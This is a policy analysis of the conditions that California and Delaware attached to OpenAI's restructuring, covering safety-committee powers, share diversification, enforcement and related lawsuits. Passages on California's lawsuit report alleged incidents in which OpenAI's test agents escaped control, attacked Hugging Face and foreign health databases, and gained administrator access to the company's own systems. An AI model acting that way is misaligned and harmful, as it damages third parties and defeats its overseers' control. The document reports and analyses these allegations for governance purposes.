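A charity has no shareholders who can sue its directors for wasting money, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous to organise a lawsuit, so American states give the job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits formed in her state. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to Delaware News.

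Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, supervises charities under a state law that also covers those formed elsewhere if they do business or hold assets in California. Either official could have asked a court to block OpenAI's restructuring, and a long court fight would have put some of the company's funding at risk. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, reported in May 2025 that the Japanese investor SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed.

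Jennings opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to advise her. A year later, she and Bonta conditionally agreed not to object. Bonta's office and the Foundation signed California's memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection the next day.

Both attorneys general wanted the deal to be financially fair to the charity, but none of their conditions offsets the stronger conflict of interest that a larger equity stake creates.

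### What OpenAI promised

The California Attorney General's MOU requires the company to have the same mission as the Foundation. It also protects the Foundation's Class N rights and the halt power of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The California attorney general's office knows more about the SSC's powers than the public does. OpenAI must send it the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, and must notify it before materially changing the committee's authority. The MOU defines that authority partly by reference to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 and to "current practice" before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in November 2025 to publish the resolution.

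The MOU lets the SSC oversee development as well as release, but the only measure it names is halting a release. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental versions that OpenAI was still testing. Without seeing the resolution and the contract, outsiders can't tell whether the committee could have stopped those tests.

Only independent directors may sit on the company's audit, pay and nominating committees, which keeps Sam Altman off all three. The MOU has no similar rule for the Foundation, so it doesn't require anyone independent of OpenAI to look after the Foundation's investments.

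The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers four times a year. Bonta's office could usefully ask at these meetings when the Foundation plans to diversify, although the MOU doesn't put that on the agenda. Directors who sit on both boards must also take annual training on their separate duties.

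OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before a change of control, a material reduction in the Class N rights, a change in the company's mission, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days start only when Bonta's office has all the material facts, so OpenAI can't use up the time with a vague notice.

Bonta can hire experts to review these transactions at the Foundation's expense, but he can't charge it for ordinary supervision. If his office wanted engineers to assess an SSC decision, or a fund manager to advise on whether the Foundation should sell shares, California would have to pay.

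### How Delaware's terms differ

Jennings's Statement of No Objection covers almost the same topics as California's MOU. Not For Private Gain matched 17 of the Statement's numbered paragraphs to paragraphs in the MOU, including those on meetings, notice, experts and training.

The main difference is the legal form. California has a signed agreement, so Bonta can sue if OpenAI breaks it. Jennings issued a statement, which presumably gives her no contract to enforce. But both officials made their non-objection depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions and reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*.

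California also negotiated to benefit its own economy. OpenAI promised to keep both headquarters in the state, and the MOU opens with several paragraphs about the jobs and tax revenue the company brings.

California's and Delaware's requirements differed slightly in wording, and the difference could have mattered. California's MOU required that, within a year, "at least one current NFP director" (the NFP is the Foundation), besides the SSC's chair, serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, one of the directors then in office had to leave the company's board. Delaware's version, as Jennings's office summarised it, required only that the Foundation have two directors without a seat on the company's board. The Foundation appointed a new director, Paul Christiano, and moved nobody. That satisfies Delaware's wording, but it satisfies California's only if "current" means whoever is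 on the board at the deadline. Even the coalition behind the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment was enough.

### What both states left out

The table compares the MOU with the five remedies.

| Remedy | Closest condition in the MOU | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory sale timetable | None | Any duty to sell shares |
| Independent investment committee | Independent committees at the company | Independent management of the Foundation's investments |
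| Separating votes from economic interest | Class N stock, which gives control without ordinary shares | A limit on the Foundation's ordinary shares |
| Recusal rules | Conflict policies, training, and the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions | A rule for the Foundation's own financial interest |
| Conditions set by attorneys general | Notice, meetings and a court for disputes | State approval before the Foundation gives up its Class N stock |

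Delaware almost certainly left the same gaps. Jennings's office listed eight commitments when it announced her decision, and none is about selling shares, managing investments or the Foundation's own financial interest. Not For Private Gain's review of the concessions in both documents doesn't mention these subjects either.

The Foundation must notify California before it moves its headquarters to Nevada, but it can sell $275 billion of ordinary shares, or decide never to sell any, without telling anyone. California generally requires charities to notify the attorney general 20 days before disposing of nearly all their assets. But legislators wrote that rule for charities formed in California, and a gradual sale might never trigger it.

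Requiring advance notice of every sale would be a bad idea, because officials would know when a huge shareholder was about to trade. It would be enough for the Foundation to file its sale plan with both states and notify them before suspending or changing it.

The list of events that require notice doesn't specifically include a decision by the Foundation's board to give up the Class N stock, although that would presumably count as a change of control. Once notified, California would have three weeks to persuade a judge that the directors were breaching their duties. If the MOU required the state's approval instead, OpenAI would have to make the case for the decision.

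### Enforcing the promises

Bonta can take disputes about the MOU to the San Francisco Superior Court, whose authority both sides accepted in advance. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can cancel it alone.

It also sets no fines and no deadlines for correcting a breach. A judge could order OpenAI to keep most of the promises, for instance by publishing the annual report or sending managers to a meeting. But the Foundation is the only party on OpenAI's side, though many of the promises are about what the company will do. If the company refused to cooperate, Bonta might have to make the Foundation use its power over the company's board.

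A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating business signed the MOU for the Foundation. The Foundation should use lawyers who work only for it in any future negotiation about loosening its financial ties to the company.

The MOU makes Bonta's agreement not to object conditional on OpenAI having left no material facts out of what it told him, and he reserved all his rights. If OpenAI hid something important, he could argue that he is free to challenge the restructuring. A court would be very reluctant to undo it, because investors have since put well over $100 billion into the new company. The threat of a challenge is more likely to get Bonta extra conditions than to bring back the old structure.

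Many more private investors may soon be able to sue OpenAI's directors. Delaware lets shareholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, but they generally need to own 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at OpenAI's November 2026 valuation. If OpenAI lists its shares, $2 million worth would be enough. The odds of winning would be poor, since Obsolete reported in 2025 that no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for neglecting its mission. Such a suit also couldn't make the Foundation diversify, because shareholders have no right to enforce a charity's duties.

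### Requests to reopen the deal

Some critics rejected the deal from the start. Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the company. The SSC chair later testified that the committee had delayed models, which is some evidence against his claim.

In May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. According to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the coalition cited evidence from the trial that OpenAI's leaders had judged its structure by what they stood to gain. It also questioned whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board, citing text messages between Altman and two Microsoft executives.

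Orson Aguilar, one of the coalition's leaders, said there was growing evidence that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta. If he is right, this is the coalition's most useful point, because Bonta's non-objection depends on his having had those facts. But the coalition's announcement didn't identify any specific fact that OpenAI had withheld.

The coalition asked Bonta to check whether OpenAI was keeping its promises and whether the Foundation's governance protected it from conflicts of interest. It also wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the stock-market listing, so that the nonprofit would get everything it was owed. If OpenAI paid any shortfall in shares, the Foundation would have more to lose from a halt. Paying in cash, or paying a separate charity, would avoid this. The coalition would probably prefer paying a separate charity, because it wants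 an independent charity to control the assets.

In its October 2026 report card, the coalition concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". It was harsher on AI safety, accusing OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and dissolving four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

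Two of the report card's claims go too far. The coalition wrote that the MOU requires the Foundation to staff the SSC properly, but the MOU only requires the company to supply the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requests. The Foundation doesn't have to request any, which is a serious gap that the states should close. The claim about the mission relies on OpenAI's description of it in public documents such as its tax return, whereas the MOU preserves the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation. In 2025, Jennings's office described that mission as including the "safe development" of the technology.

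OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered the report card publicly. When its lawyers replied to an earlier petition in May 2025, they suggested that OpenAI's critics were echoing its competitors' arguments. Obsolete found Musk's name nearly 20 times in the 13-page letter. By early December 2026, Bonta had not announced any change to the MOU, but he had sued OpenAI on other grounds.

### California's lawsuit

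Bonta filed the suit against both the Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It claims that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models during testing, missed or ignored signs that the models had escaped, and learned of the attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it.

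Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

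OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July, and would keep working with Bonta's office.

Bonta brought the lawsuit under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a whole community shares. The suit does not rely on the MOU or claim a breach of charitable duties. He could have filed the same suit against an AI company with no charity above it.

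He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of about 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements to customers separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting its misleading marketing messages for pelvic implants this way.

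The suit could still help with the conflict of interest. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would take that decision away from directors whose charity profits when the share price rises. The evidence might also show what the SSC knew before the attack. In the complaint's introduction, Bonta refers to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and doesn't distinguish what each did.

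### What Musk's defeat settled

Musk sued to undo the restructuring, remove Altman, and have up to $134 billion paid to the Foundation, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected his claims after deliberating for two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury found he had sued too late, and that the judge agreed.

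The verdict therefore leaves OpenAI's structure in place without deciding whether it is lawful. The jurors never reached the question of whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports, although one of OpenAI's lawyers, William Savitt, said they had found Musk's accusations to be "stories, not facts".

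Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust failed because he missed a three-year deadline. California's attorney general generally has ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust, so Bonta or a successor could challenge the October 2025 restructuring until 2035. Bonta's agreement not to object would be a much bigger obstacle than the ten-year limit.

Bonta had declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025. The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that Bonta's office told Musk he had not shown how his suit would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk's lawyer denied this. The exchange shows why states usually leave these cases to a public official, since a competitor may invoke a charity's mission to harm a rival.

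### How the states could add conditions now

A settlement of California's lawsuit looks like the most practical route to share sales. A judge who ruled for Bonta would have little reason to order them in a case about security testing, but the two sides can agree to broader terms, and the Foundation is already a defendant. If the judge made the settlement a court order, OpenAI could be held in contempt for breaking it. Bonta shouldn't weaken the limits on testing in return for a sale timetable, because the limits deal with the danger directly.

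He could also ask OpenAI to amend the MOU. Several useful changes would only extend existing clauses. The Foundation could promise to file a sale plan, give notice before suspending it, pay for experts to review the plan and the SSC's records, and get state approval before giving up its Class N stock. OpenAI would have to agree to each change, and it has less reason to do so outside a lawsuit.

OpenAI's stock-market listing gives the attorneys general some leverage, even though neither has to approve it and the MOU doesn't require notice of it. OpenAI would have to tell investors about any serious dispute over who controls the company, and investors might then pay less for the shares. If OpenAI changed its certificate of incorporation in a way that materially weakened the Class N rights, it would have to give California 21 days' notice.

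The SEC is less likely to impose conditions. Ten state attorneys general have asked it to examine Altman's business dealings before the listing, according to the report card. The SEC can require OpenAI to disclose conflicts of interest, but it normally can't make a shareholder sell. The Foundation could voluntarily put its sale timetable in the prospectus. Investors might then be able to sue if the Foundation had never intended to follow it, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the attorneys general.

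In 2025 the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* accused OpenAI of breaching its charitable trust. Suing on that ground would be slower and riskier than settling. If serious breaches were proved, a court could remove directors or order changes to the investments. But holding too many OpenAI shares a year after receiving them is probably not a breach, especially since Bonta knew about the stake and accepted it. He would have a much stronger case if he had evidence that directors had approved a dangerous release to protect the endowment.

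Legislators could require any charity that controls an AI company to diversify. New York's legislature decided where the value of Empire Blue Cross would go, which is some precedent for a law about one organisation's shares. OpenAI could argue that only Delaware may regulate how a Delaware corporation is run, so a Delaware law would be safer than a Californian one. Politics may be a bigger problem. In 2025 Diane Papan, a member of California's state assembly, introduced a bill to stop conversions like the one OpenAI was then planning, but she later replaced its entire text with provisions about aircraft liens.

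### The case for restraint

Attorneys general have no special skill in managing investments. If Bonta and Jennings had made the Foundation sell all its shares at the October 2025 valuation, it would have received about $130 billion for a stake worth roughly $275 billion a year later. The shares might have fallen instead, but officials who force a sale don't bear the loss if they are wrong.

The states can hire expertise, as Jennings did with Moelis. They can also avoid most investment decisions by requiring equal sales over several years and leaving the details to an independent committee. They should be especially wary of giving themselves the power to approve each sale, because whenever AI shares had a bad week, there would be a political argument about whether to delay selling.

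A harder problem is that both attorneys general are elected, and both offices were on the ballot in November 2026. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor when he blocked a charity from diversifying out of its shares in the Hershey chocolate company. A future attorney general of California might likewise want the Foundation to keep its shares because a large sale would upset local investors, or might press it to spend more in the state.

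California also has a financial interest, because it would collect less tax from OpenAI's employees and investors if a safety halt reduced the company's value. The attorney general doesn't run the state's budget, so this pressure is much weaker than that on the Foundation's directors. But an official who wants to be re-elected may still hesitate to anger a large employer.

These are good reasons to fix the rules in advance and leave officials little discretion. They are also reasons not to rely on the MOU alone, because a future attorney general friendly to OpenAI could end it with the Foundation's written consent and without asking a court. If the sale timetable were a court order, the two sides would have to persuade a judge to change it.
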